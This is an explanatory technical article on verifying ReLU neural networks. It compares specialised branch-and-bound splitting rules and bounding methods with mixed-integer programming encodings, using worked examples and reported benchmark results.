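# Branch-and-bound on ReLU activations compared with mixed-integer programming for verifying neural networks

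## What is verified and what makes a property hard

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only individual inputs. The region might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, or every sensor reading that fits a certain encounter between two aircraft. It contains too many inputs to run one by one, so a verifier (the program that looks for the proof) has to reason about all of them together.

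Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU has two phases, passing and blocking. Verification is hard because the phases change from one input to another. If a verifier knew the phase of every ReLU, the network would be a linear function and its minimum would be easy to find.

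The two dominant exact approaches are specialised branch-and-bound and mixed-integer programming (MIP). Specialised branch-and-bound is a search written for neural networks. It splits the problem into subproblems, computes a bound on each, and discards those whose bound rules out a violation. The MIP approach writes the whole problem as a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, then runs a general commercial solver such as Gurobi on it. Which approach is faster seems to depend on how hard the property is, and researchers use "hard" in several senses.

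### From a property to a minimum

A property is a statement about the network's output that must hold for every input in a given region. The most common kind is robustness, which requires a correctly classified image to keep its label when each pixel changes by at most epsilon, the perturbation size. An input in the region that breaks the property is a counterexample. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) defines complete verification as verification that must end with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. Incomplete verifiers prove some true properties and leave others undecided. An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample directly, so it can disprove a property but cannot prove one.

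In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) reduce all such questions to one about a minimum. If the property requires a weighted combination of the outputs to exceed a threshold, they add a layer that computes the combination and subtracts the threshold. The network then has a single output, and the property holds exactly when the minimum of that output over the region is above zero. Robustness for a classifier of handwritten digits requires nine such inequalities, one for each wrong digit. A few extra ReLUs can compute the smallest of the nine differences, which again gives a single output.

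A verifier rarely needs the exact minimum output, because any lower bound above zero proves the property and any input with an output of zero or less disproves it. The true minimum still matters because its distance from zero, called the margin, determines how loose a lower bound can be and still prove the property.

### Two neurons, worked by hand

The running example of Bunel and colleagues has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2. Two hidden neurons compute a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), and the output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5.

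The first step is to find intermediate bounds, the lower and upper limits l and u on the input of each hidden neuron. Interval arithmetic finds them by taking the worst case of every term separately. It puts both x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 between −4 and 4. Both ReLUs are unstable because their inputs can take either sign within the region, which leaves their phases undecided. A ReLU would simply pass its input on if l were positive, and would always output zero if u were negative. One more step of interval arithmetic puts a and b between 0 and 4, so y ≥ −8. This bound is too weak to prove the property. It is also looser than necessary, since y = −8 would require x1 + x2 to equal 4 and −4 at once.

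The triangle relaxation recovers some of the lost connection. It replaces the bent graph of an unstable ReLU, with input z and output h, by the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The first two constraints follow the two pieces of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line joining the ends of the graph. All three are linear, so a linear-programming solver can minimise the output subject to them. With l = −4 and u = 4, the third constraint becomes a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 2 for one neuron and b ≤ −(x1 + x2)/2 + 2 for the other. Adding them cancels the inputs and leaves a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4. The property holds, with a margin of 1, and the proof took no splitting at all. (The paper prints −3 for this bound, which must be a slip: the input (2, 2) gives y = −4.)

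Here the relaxed minimum equals the true one, but in general it is lower. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) exploit this gap in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by building networks from pairs of ReLUs that share an input. As a small example of such a pair, take ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) for s between −2 and 2, which is never negative. At s = −1, the triangle relaxation of the second ReLU allows an output of 0.5 although the true output is 0, and the relaxed minimum is −0.5. That bound is too low to prove even that the difference exceeds −0.1. Splitting on the second ReLU fixes this. When s ≤ 0, the second term is 0, so the difference is at least 0; when s ≥ 0, the difference is exactly 1. Branch-and-bound makes splits like this one, and so does a MIP solver, by branching on a 0-1 variable that represents the ReLU's phase.

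The triangle relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where it admits outputs up to −lu/(u − l) although the ReLU returns 0. For the two-neuron network this gap is 2, and halving both l and u would halve it. Tighter intermediate bounds thus shrink every triangle, and sometimes they show that a ReLU assumed to be unstable never changes phase. Computing these bounds also takes time, and verifiers differ a good deal in how much time they spend on it.

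### Four meanings of "hard"

In the first sense, a property is harder when more ReLUs are unstable, because k unstable ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of phases. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives the example that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. Measurements in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) support this. Two networks with identical architectures differed by two orders of magnitude in verification time, and solving time correlated more closely with the number of ReLUs that the verifier could not prove stable than with the total number of ReLUs. It also correlated with the number of wrong labels that the verifier could not rule out beforehand.

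Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a property is to verify. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, tested α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses graphics processors. On a network with 500 ReLUs and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, it could neither prove nor refute the property for half of the images. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, it decided every image, taking 2 seconds on average. Much of the difference comes from training, since the large network's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 29% of images correctly.

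Network size reliably affects how long each step takes. Bunel and colleagues report that solving one linear program takes 0.17 seconds on a convolutional network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on a similar one with 4,804. In an hour, a solver can therefore complete about 21,000 linear programs on the smaller network but fewer than 1,800 on the larger. A search on the larger network may time out while its tree of subproblems is still small.

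Difficulty can also depend on the margin. In tests on small networks, Bunel and colleagues found that properties with a large margin, whether true or false, were easy and that those with a small margin were significantly harder. True properties with a small margin are harder because a lower bound completes the proof only if its error is smaller than the margin. A small margin therefore does not make a true property hard to prove where the relaxation is tight. In the two-neuron network, y > −4.001 has a margin of one thousandth, and adding the same two inequalities proves it.

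Troxell and colleagues try to measure these sources of difficulty separately. Their "Difficulty Profile" estimates the margin by sampling, the error of interval bounds relative to that margin, the fraction of unstable neurons, the variety of locally linear behaviour in the region, and the number of input coordinates to which the margin is sensitive. They ran five verifiers on two existing benchmarks and on 225 constructed properties, all true by design. On some constructed properties with almost no variety of local behaviour, the verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds grew looser. The unstable fraction had little effect on timeouts when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. So the number of unstable ReLUs can also be a poor guide to difficulty, though it is a better one than the total number of ReLUs.

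The last meaning, that one particular solver takes a long time on a property, is the most likely to mislead. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) sorts its properties by the running time of BaBSR, the branch-and-bound verifier that Bunel and colleagues introduced, which splits the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the output bound. Properties that BaBSR solved within 800 seconds count as easy, those that took between 800 and 2,400 seconds as medium, and slower ones as hard. BaBSR therefore has no timeouts on the easy and medium sets, and the paper says that its timeout rates there are not comparable with those of other methods. For one of their comparisons, Bunel and colleagues instead called a property simple if MIPplanet, their full MIP encoding run on Gurobi, solved it within 100 seconds.

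Either choice can create a false pattern. If two solvers are equally good on average but each is slow by chance on different properties, sorting by the first solver's time puts its unlucky cases in the hard group, where the second solver will look better. Bunel and colleagues found that almost all the methods slowed down on the same problems in one set of small networks, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the property rather than from a solver's bad luck. Sorting by perturbation size avoids the bias because epsilon does not depend on any solver.

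### Why the middle is hardest

Raising ε enlarges the region, so the minimum output cannot rise and the range of each neuron's input cannot narrow. If the inputs of the two-neuron network range from −ε to ε, the true minimum of y is −2ε, and interval arithmetic gives −4ε. Below ε = 1.25, interval arithmetic alone proves y > −5. From 1.25 up to 2.5, the proof needs the triangle relaxation. From 2.5 on, the property is false, and the corner (ε, ε) is a counterexample. Larger networks usually have a range of ε, around the point where the property becomes false, in which quickly computed bounds no longer suffice and counterexamples, if there are any, are rare.

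*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* explains that properties are easy to decide at small epsilon because most ReLUs keep a single phase, and at large epsilon because counterexamples can be easy to detect. It places the hardest values in between, where many ReLUs are unstable. Instability alone cannot explain the difficulty, because still larger values leave at least as many ReLUs unstable. Large values become easy because a refutation needs only one point, whereas a proof has to cover the entire region.

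In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) define an input's critical epsilon as the largest perturbation that provably leaves its label correct. They searched for it in 2,301 network-image pairs, using twelve handwritten-digit classifiers and allowing an hour of processor time per query. In 61 pairs, timeouts or other failures left a gap between the largest value proved safe and the smallest value refuted.

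A weaker solver has a much wider gap. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the open-source MIP solver SYMPHONY an hour per query on three small digit classifiers, and deliberately concentrated their queries around the switch. Of 798 queries, 474 timed out, including most of those that should have had a counterexample. SYMPHONY found only 36 counterexamples. They suggest this is because a general MIP solver runs no adversarial attack. They also caution that SYMPHONY is not a state-of-the-art baseline, so the results are little guide to how Gurobi would perform. But the results do show that large perturbations are easy only for a verifier with a good way to find counterexamples.

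### Timeouts, curves and the question

Verification is NP-complete, and Bunel and colleagues conclude that a meaningful comparison of methods has to be experimental. Experiments need a time limit, and a property that reaches it is left undecided. Its true solving time could be slightly or far above the limit. Average times are therefore misleading when timeouts are common, because each timeout is counted as taking only the time limit. Raising the limit may also change little. For Liao and colleagues' 500-ReLU network, raising it from 10 seconds to 2,000 increased the share of images proved robust from 33% to 40%.

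Most papers plot the results as one curve per method, with time on the horizontal axis and the percentage of properties solved on the vertical. The method with the higher curve at a given time has solved more properties by then, and the gap between a curve's right-hand end and 100% is the share left undecided. If two curves cross, one method solves more within short time limits and the other solves more within long ones. The curves do not show which properties each method solved. Two methods can each solve 60% of the properties but solve quite different sets, and a method that solves fewer overall can still be faster on many individual properties.

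Bunel and colleagues drew such curves for their two convolutional networks, with a one-hour limit and a range of perturbation sizes on each. On the smaller network, BaBSR was far ahead on easy properties, but its lead shrank as they got harder, and MIPplanet narrowly won on the hardest. On the larger network, BaBSR was well ahead throughout. Two networks are too few to show whether the faster method changes with difficulty and whether that change depends on the network, particularly as these two differ in both size and the time each linear program takes. The one-hour limit may also have ended runs on the larger network before BaBSR reached the stage at which it fell behind on the smaller one.

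## How branch-and-bound chooses a neuron to split

Branch-and-bound keeps a list of subproblems that might still contain a counterexample. Each subproblem consists of the original region together with a phase, passing or blocking, for every ReLU that the search has split so far. The list starts with one entry, the whole region with no splits. In the version that Bunel and colleagues use, the search then repeats four steps:

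1. Take the subproblem with the lowest lower bound off the list.
2. Choose one of its unstable ReLUs and create two children. In one child the ReLU's input z is at least zero, so the ReLU passes it on. In the other z is at most zero, so the ReLU blocks it.
3. Compute a lower bound on the output for each child, and run the real network on an input from each.
4. Discard a child whose bound is above zero, and put any other child on the list.

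If a real run gives an output of zero or less, the search stops with a counterexample. If the list of subproblems becomes empty, the property holds. One of the two must happen eventually, because every split leaves fewer unstable ReLUs, and a subproblem with none left is an ordinary linear program with an exact answer. The method is practical only if the bounds rule out most combinations of phases early.

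Taking the subproblem with the lowest bound first directs the search to where the output might be lowest, which helps it find counterexamples. When the property is true, the order hardly matters, because the search has to discard every subproblem. The choice of ReLU matters either way, because a split that raises neither child's bound replaces one subproblem with two that are just as hard.

### A network with three neurons

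A small example shows how much the choice can matter. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and h3 = ReLU(x), and the output is

y = h1 + h2 − h3 + 0.25.

The property is y > 0. It holds because h1 and h3 always cancel, which leaves y = ReLU(−x) + 0.25, whose minimum is 0.25.

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately and loses this cancellation. To minimize y, a linear-programming solver sets h1 and h2 to max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which add up to |x|, and sets h3 to the top side of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. The relaxed output is then |x| − x/2 − 0.25, which has a minimum of −0.25 at x = 0, so the relaxation cannot verify the property. The real network gives y = 0.25 at x = 0, so that point is not a counterexample, and the verifier has to split.

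Splitting h3 finishes the proof. If h3 passes, then x ≥ 0 and h3 = x, so the relaxed output is |x| − x + 0.25 = 0.25. If h3 blocks, then x ≤ 0 and h3 = 0, so the relaxed output is |x| + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. Both children have positive bounds, so the list is empty after three linear programs.

Splitting h1 does not improve the output's lower bound if the verifier leaves the intermediate bounds of h3 at −1 and 1. For x ≥ 0 the relaxed output becomes x/2 − 0.25, and for x ≤ 0 it becomes −3x/2 − 0.25. Both have a minimum of −0.25 at x = 0, the same as before the split. A good branching rule should therefore pick h3 without solving linear programs for every candidate.

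### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the range of x at zero fixes all three ReLUs of the small network in one step. Bunel and colleagues point out two general advantages of input splits. Each half of a box is another box, so the verifier can easily recompute tighter intermediate bounds in every layer. Also, neither half can be empty, whereas there may be no input that produces a given combination of ReLU phases. A ReLU split by itself also does little to tighten the bounds in earlier layers.

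A simple input-splitting method halves the longest side of the box of allowed inputs. BaBSB, a more careful method, tries halving each side in turn, computes a quick bound for both halves, and picks the side whose worse half has the highest bound. This is practical for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs. For a handwritten-digit image with 784 pixels, the same rule would need 1,568 bounds for every decision. Halving the range of a single pixel also usually changes very little in later layers, and halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

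ReLU splits act directly on the neurons that make the relaxation loose. They also give the search more candidates, since a large convolutional network can have many more unstable ReLUs than inputs. BaBSR therefore splits ReLUs, and needs a fast way to rank hundreds or thousands of them.

### The bound behind the score

The most direct way to choose a split, known in integer programming as full strong branching, is to bound both children of every candidate and keep the best. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) calls this impractical for neural networks. Even on the smaller convolutional network in the BaBSR experiments, a single decision would take nearly seven minutes of the one-hour limit if all the ReLUs were unstable.

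BaBSR instead estimates the improvement, using a bound from *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). Wong and Kolter wanted a bound that was fast enough to compute while training robust networks. Once the intermediate bounds are known, computing it takes one backward pass through the network and no linear-programming solver.

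The pass encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Let r = u/(u − l), which is the slope of the triangle's top side. For every z between l and u,

rz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l).

A ReLU that always passes has slope 1 and one that always blocks has slope 0, and in both cases the two lines coincide.

The pass starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values plus a constant. Suppose that a neuron's value h has coefficient a in this sum. If a is positive, ah is smallest when h lies on the lower line, so ah ≥ arz. If a is negative, ah is smallest on the upper line, so ah ≥ arz − arl. In both cases the coefficient of z is ar, but a negative coefficient also costs a constant amount:

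ah ≥ arz − g, where g = max(−a, 0) · (−ul)/(u − l).

The neuron's input z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a bias b. Substituting that sum adds arb to the constant part of the bound and gives the coefficients for the previous layer. This step repeats layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function of the inputs reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one.

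In the three-neuron network every r is 1/2, and only h3 has a negative coefficient, with g = 0.5. The backward pass gives y ≥ x/2 − x/2 − x/2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −x/2 − 0.25, which is −0.75 at x = 1. This is looser than the linear program's bound of −0.25 because the backward pass uses the lower line rz, which is negative when z is negative, while a ReLU's output is never negative.

### From the bound to the BaBSR score

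A single unstable ReLU contributes arb − g to the constant part of this bound. Fixing its phase removes the gap between the lines, so g disappears and the slope changes from r to 0 or 1. A blocking ReLU contributes 0, and a passing one contributes ab. The constant part therefore changes by

g − arb if the ReLU blocks, and
g + (1 − r)ab if it passes.

BaBSR takes the smaller of these two changes and uses its absolute value as the score:

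s = | g + min(−arb, (1 − r)ab) |.

It then splits the ReLU with the largest score. The same backward pass computes the coefficient a for every neuron, so one pass is enough to score them all.

With a bias of zero, the score is g. The factor −ul/(u − l) is the height of the triangle at z = 0, and a measures how strongly the output depends on the neuron. The score is high when the triangle is tall and the coefficient is large and negative. In the three-neuron network, the score is 0.5 for h3 and 0 for h1 and h2, so BaBSR splits h3, which completes the proof.

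Biases make the score harder to interpret. Since r lies between 0 and 1, −arb and (1 − r)ab have opposite signs, so the minimum in the formula is never positive. If it outweighs g, the formula predicts that one child's bound will fall, but taking the absolute value makes the score positive, so a neuron with a large bias can rank highly because of a predicted fall in the bound.

### What the score leaves out

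Changing a slope from r to 0 or 1 also changes the coefficients that the backward pass sends to every earlier layer and to the inputs. The score omits this effect, which can be as large as the part it includes. If h3 passes, the constant part of the backward-pass bound rises by 0.5, as the score predicts, but the coefficient of x changes from −1/2 to −1, which lowers the minimum by 0.5 and cancels the gain. If h3 blocks, the coefficient of x becomes 0, which raises the bound by another 0.5, for a total gain of 1.

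| Lower bound on y | No split | h3 passes | h3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear program | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The estimate of 0.5 is wrong for both children under the backward-pass bound but happens to be exactly right under the linear program. BaBSR bounds its children with a linear program, so the rough score works well here.

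Including the effect on earlier layers would take up to two more backward passes for each candidate. Bunel and colleagues left it out because they observed, on several datasets, that the terms they kept usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes. This may not hold for other networks.

The score also ignores what a split implies about other neurons. Splitting h1 fixes the sign of x, and therefore the phases of h2 and h3. A verifier that used this information to recompute their intermediate bounds would finish the proof immediately, yet h1 scores zero. BaBSR could not use it, because after a split it updates intermediate bounds only in later layers, and h3 is in the same layer as h1. For each updated bound, it takes the better of interval arithmetic and the backward-pass bound. The score's omission should matter most in networks with strongly correlated neurons.

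Liao and colleagues give an example in which the score can be too high or too low. A ReLU p feeds another ReLU q with weight c, and q feeds the output with weight d. There are no biases, r is 1/2 for both ReLUs, and the goal is an upper bound on the output. If c and d have opposite signs, the score of p is 0, and treating p exactly gains nothing. If both weights are positive, the score is cd/4, which is the largest possible gain. If both are negative, the score is again cd/4, but the real gain can be anything from 0 to cd/2. The gain depends on whether the input of q is positive at the solution of the relaxed problem, and the backward pass does not compute that solution.

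When all the scores are close to zero, they are a poor guide to the best split. Bunel and colleagues also found that splitting the sparsest convolutional layer, the one whose weight matrix is mostly zeros, often barely improved the bound. BaBSR therefore avoids splitting that layer until every other score is small, and then switches to another method, such as choosing at random with a preference for the other layers. De Palma and colleagues describe a different fallback, which picks the ReLU with the largest g.

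These errors are the tradeoff for BaBSR's speed. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that it may need many more branches than a more careful method, but they often found the tradeoff worthwhile. Whether it is worthwhile should depend on how deep the search has to go. A wasted split near the top of the tree doubles the work below it, which adds little computation if each child needs only a few more splits, but a great deal if each needs thousands.

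### Testing a shortlist

Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced, takes somewhat more time on each decision. It uses the fast-to-compute scores only to shortlist splits, then tries out each one on the shortlist.

The shortlist contains at most two neurons from each layer, the one with the highest modified BaBSR score and the one with the largest g. A network with three hidden layers therefore has at most six candidates, however many neurons it has. For each candidate, FSB creates both children and computes their bounds by bound propagation. It then splits the candidate for which the smaller of the two bounds is largest. These bounds include the effect on earlier layers that the score leaves out.

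The modified score uses the larger estimated change instead of the smaller one. De Palma and colleagues say this favours splits that help both children, but the signs in their formula imply the opposite. The slip probably matters little, because the trial stage evaluates each candidate by its worse child.

Two papers have compared the splitting rules inside GPU verifiers on the same three networks, Base, Wide and Deep, which classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) repeated the comparison on a newer graphics card. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time per property.

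| Source | Network | BaBSR rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Base | 509,609 branches, 226 s | 208,018 branches, 118 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Wide | 217,691 branches, 118 s | 116,912 branches, 78 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Deep | 205 branches, 6.1 s | 41 branches, 5.7 s |
| Li and colleagues | Base | 63,474 branches, 41 s | 34,936 branches, 26 s |
| Li and colleagues | Wide | 33,533 branches, 25 s | 19,768 branches, 20 s |
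| Li and colleagues | Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |

FSB needs fewer branches on every network, but it saves much less time than the branch counts suggest. In the later test on Deep, it reduced the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 6 but was still slightly slower, because most of those properties need almost no branching and computing the trial bounds takes time. A few hard properties also dominate these means. On Base, Li and colleagues report medians of only 52 branches for BaBSR and 32 for FSB. FSB's extra computation per decision saves time mainly on properties that need a large tree.

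Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe FSB as a one-step lookahead and the state-of-the-art branching rule in α,β-CROWN. Looking one step ahead cannot show whether a split will make later splits more effective, and newer rules try to look further ahead or learn from past searches.

### Bounding a child with a linear program

Bounding the two children usually takes most of the verifier's time, however it chooses the neuron. BaBSR gives each child to Gurobi as a linear program. The program contains the network's weighted sums and a triangle for every ReLU that is still unstable. Each split adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and h = z for a passing ReLU, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0 for a blocking one. Gurobi returns the exact minimum of the relaxation and the input at which it occurs. BaBSR then runs the real network on that input to check for a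 counterexample.

A linear program makes full use of the splits, because the constraint z ≥ 0 excludes every input for which z is negative. It also detects impossible combinations of phases, because they leave the program with no solution. The drawback is the time each program takes to solve, especially on larger networks.

### Bounding a child by propagation

Bound propagation works like the backward pass above but leaves the slope of each neuron's lower line open. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so it can serve as the lower line. Wong and Kolter always set α = r. α-CROWN starts with some value of α for each neuron and improves it by gradient ascent. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each α would affect the bound, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that improves the bound most. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used such gradient-tightened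 bounds to speed up the bounding step of branch-and-bound, and reported speedups of up to five times over earlier verifiers.

In the three-neuron network, slopes α1 and α2 for h1 and h2 give

y ≥ (α1 − α2 − 1/2)x − 0.25.

With both slopes at 1/2, this gives the weak bound of −0.75. Setting α1 = 1/2 and α2 = 0 removes x and gives −0.25, which matches the linear program. If h3 passes, the bound becomes (α1 − α2 − 1)x + 0.25. The fixed slopes gained nothing for this child, but setting α1 = 1 and α2 = 0 raises its bound to 0.25.

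Gradient ascent on α cannot move the upper line, because its position depends entirely on l and u. Li and colleagues stress this asymmetry between the two lines and conclude that branching should concentrate on errors from the upper one. The BaBSR score already largely does this. Its main term, g, measures how much using the upper line loosens the bound, and is zero for any neuron whose coefficient is positive.

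Even with α adjusted, the bound can be too loose. When the search fixes a ReLU as passing, propagation replaces the ReLU with h = z but still minimises over the whole input region, including inputs where z is negative. Suppose a child requires x ≥ 0 and propagation has reduced the output to x + 0.5. Over the range from −1 to 1, the minimum is −0.5, so the verifier keeps the child, although the output is never below 0.5 within the child.

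β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. For a passing ReLU it subtracts βz from the expression during the backward pass, and for a blocking one it adds βz. Inside the child, either change can only lower the expression, so the result is a valid lower bound whatever the value of β. In the example the expression becomes x + 0.5 − βx, and β = 1 gives the correct minimum of 0.5. A poor choice such as β = 3 gives −1.5, which is useless but still valid. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes.

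Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program. In practice the verifier stops after a limited number of steps, so its bound may be slightly looser. Its bound can also be tighter than the linear program's, because the method can improve the intermediate bounds along with the output bound, whereas the linear program keeps the intermediate bounds fixed.

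The multipliers can also be used to detect impossible combinations of phases. Suppose one split requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another requires x ≤ 0. With the same multiplier β on both, the added terms are −β(x − 0.5) + βx = 0.5β. This sum grows without limit as β increases, so the bound eventually rises above zero and the search discards the child, which contains no inputs. Earlier propagation methods could not detect such children, so a complete verifier that used them also had to call a linear-programming solver.

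### Why propagation suits GPUs

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it applies the same arithmetic to large amounts of data at once. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplications by the network's weight matrices, or of convolutions, which machine-learning software already runs efficiently on GPUs. Every subproblem uses the same network and differs only in its bounds and splits, so a verifier can process many of them in one batch. De Palma and colleagues took between 100 and 1,600 subproblems off the list at a time, and in some experiments computed up to 45,000 bounds at once.

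A bound is also valid at every stage of the optimisation, so the verifier can run a fixed number of steps on the whole batch and stop, without waiting for the slowest subproblem to converge. General linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise in this way and typically run on CPUs. Li and colleagues add that calling one from inside a GPU verifier causes severe delays, because thousands of subproblems would have to wait for it.

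Faster bounds change how a verifier should divide its computing time. De Palma and colleagues' verifier computes intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, because updating them would take up too much of each round. The resulting bounds are looser, but the verifier examines more subproblems in the same time, and this worked better overall in their tests. They also observed that splits improve the bound less as the tree gets deeper. Their verifier therefore estimates when extra optimisation steps would help more than another split, and from then on runs those extra steps on each subproblem.

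On Base, BaBSR with linear programs averaged 1,021 branches and 2,368 seconds per property, and 36% of the properties reached the one-hour limit. With the same branching rule, β-CROWN averaged 509,609 branches in 226 seconds, and 6% of the properties timed out. The rate rose from roughly 0.4 branches per second to more than 2,200. β-CROWN used a new bounding method and also ran on a GPU instead of an ordinary processor, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. A search that examines 5,000 times as many subproblems in the same time can tolerate many poor splits, but if no child is ever discarded, the extra speed adds only about twelve levels to the tree.

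## How a mixed-integer solver handles the same problem

The MIP approach represents the phase of each unstable ReLU with a 0-1 variable and leaves all the splitting and bounding to a general solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX.

### The big-M encoding

Take an unstable ReLU with input z, output h and intermediate bounds l and u. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues use has four inequalities and one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

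h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 puts the ReLU in its blocking phase. The third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, and with h ≥ 0 this gives h = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l.

If δ = 1, the ReLU is in its passing phase. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. The first inequality then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway.

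The name "big-M" comes from switching a constraint off by adding a large constant, usually written M. Here the constants are u and −l, so the intermediate bounds determine their size. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable because it reduces to h = z or h = 0.

### Relaxing the variable gives the triangle

A MIP solver starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For a given z, the upper limit on h is then

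h ≤ min(uδ, z − l(1 − δ)),

with δ free to make this limit as high as possible. The first term rises with δ and the second falls, because l is negative. Their minimum is therefore largest where they are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The other two sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, were in the encoding from the start. Conversely, every point in the triangle satisfies the relaxed encoding with this value of δ, so the two regions are identical.

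Given the same intermediate bounds, BaBSR and a MIP solver can start from the same lower bound. They also split in the same way, because setting δ to 0 or 1 imposes exactly the constraints that BaBSR puts on its two children. A MIP solver is itself a branch-and-bound solver, but a general one that is also built for scheduling, logistics and many other problems.

The two can still choose different splits. A MIP solver normally branches on a variable whose value in the relaxed solution is fractional. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, the relaxed minimum is at x = 0 with h3 = 0.5, which forces δ3 = 1/2. Both h1 and h2 are zero there, so δ1 and δ2 can be whole numbers, and they are whole numbers in the corner solutions that linear-programming solvers usually return. The solver would therefore branch on h3 and finish the proof without any score based on the network's weights.

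### What a general solver adds

Gurobi and CPLEX are commercial programs whose exact rules are not public, but the main components of such solvers are well known.

Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. It removes redundant constraints, fixes variables that can take only one value, and tightens coefficients. Zero weights make this simplification easier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, introduced the verifier MIPVerify and reports a test on a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs. Setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero reduced the mean time from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that the smaller problem and its narrower range of coefficients could both help.

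Cutting planes tighten the relaxation without splitting. The solver looks for a linear inequality that the current relaxed solution violates but every solution with whole-number δ satisfies, adds it, and solves again. Specialised verifiers have since adopted cuts too.

Mixed-integer solvers commonly record how much the bound rose each time they branched on a variable, and use the averages to rank later choices. Early in the search, when there are few records, the solver can try some branches and measure the increase directly. BaBSR's score uses only the weights and the current bounds, not the increases recorded from earlier splits. If using those records helps, it should help most in long searches.

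Conflict analysis lets the solver use what made one branch infeasible to rule out others. For example, if δ1 = 1 requires x ≥ 0.5 and δ2 = 0 requires x ≤ 0, the two can't hold together. Once the solver has found this, it can add the constraint δ1 ≤ δ2, which rules the pair out everywhere else in the tree. BaBSR does not use conflict analysis, but Bunel and colleagues note that two earlier verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, do.

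Finally, the solver runs heuristics that search for good feasible solutions, which in verification are potential counterexamples. Together with the tree search, these heuristics can find counterexamples that an attack misses. On one digit classifier at ε = 0.4, 39.22% of test images were either already misclassified or had a counterexample that a gradient descent attack found. MIPVerify, running on Gurobi, raised the figure to 48.98% and proved every remaining image robust.

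The quality of these components varies a lot between solvers. On another digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues measured a mean of 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, compared with 18.9 for Cbc and 35.8 for GLPK, which are both open source. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of the images. Results reported for MIP therefore depend on the solver, and often on its version.

In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) ran Gurobi with and without its default cuts on 100 robustness problems for a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs. Within the 30-minute limit, Gurobi solved none of the problems without cuts and 21 with them. The cuts also reduced the typical gap between its best solution and its bound from 126% to 6%. The task was harder than verification because Gurobi had to find the exact optimum, while verification can stop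 once the optimum's sign is known.

### What a general solver does not know

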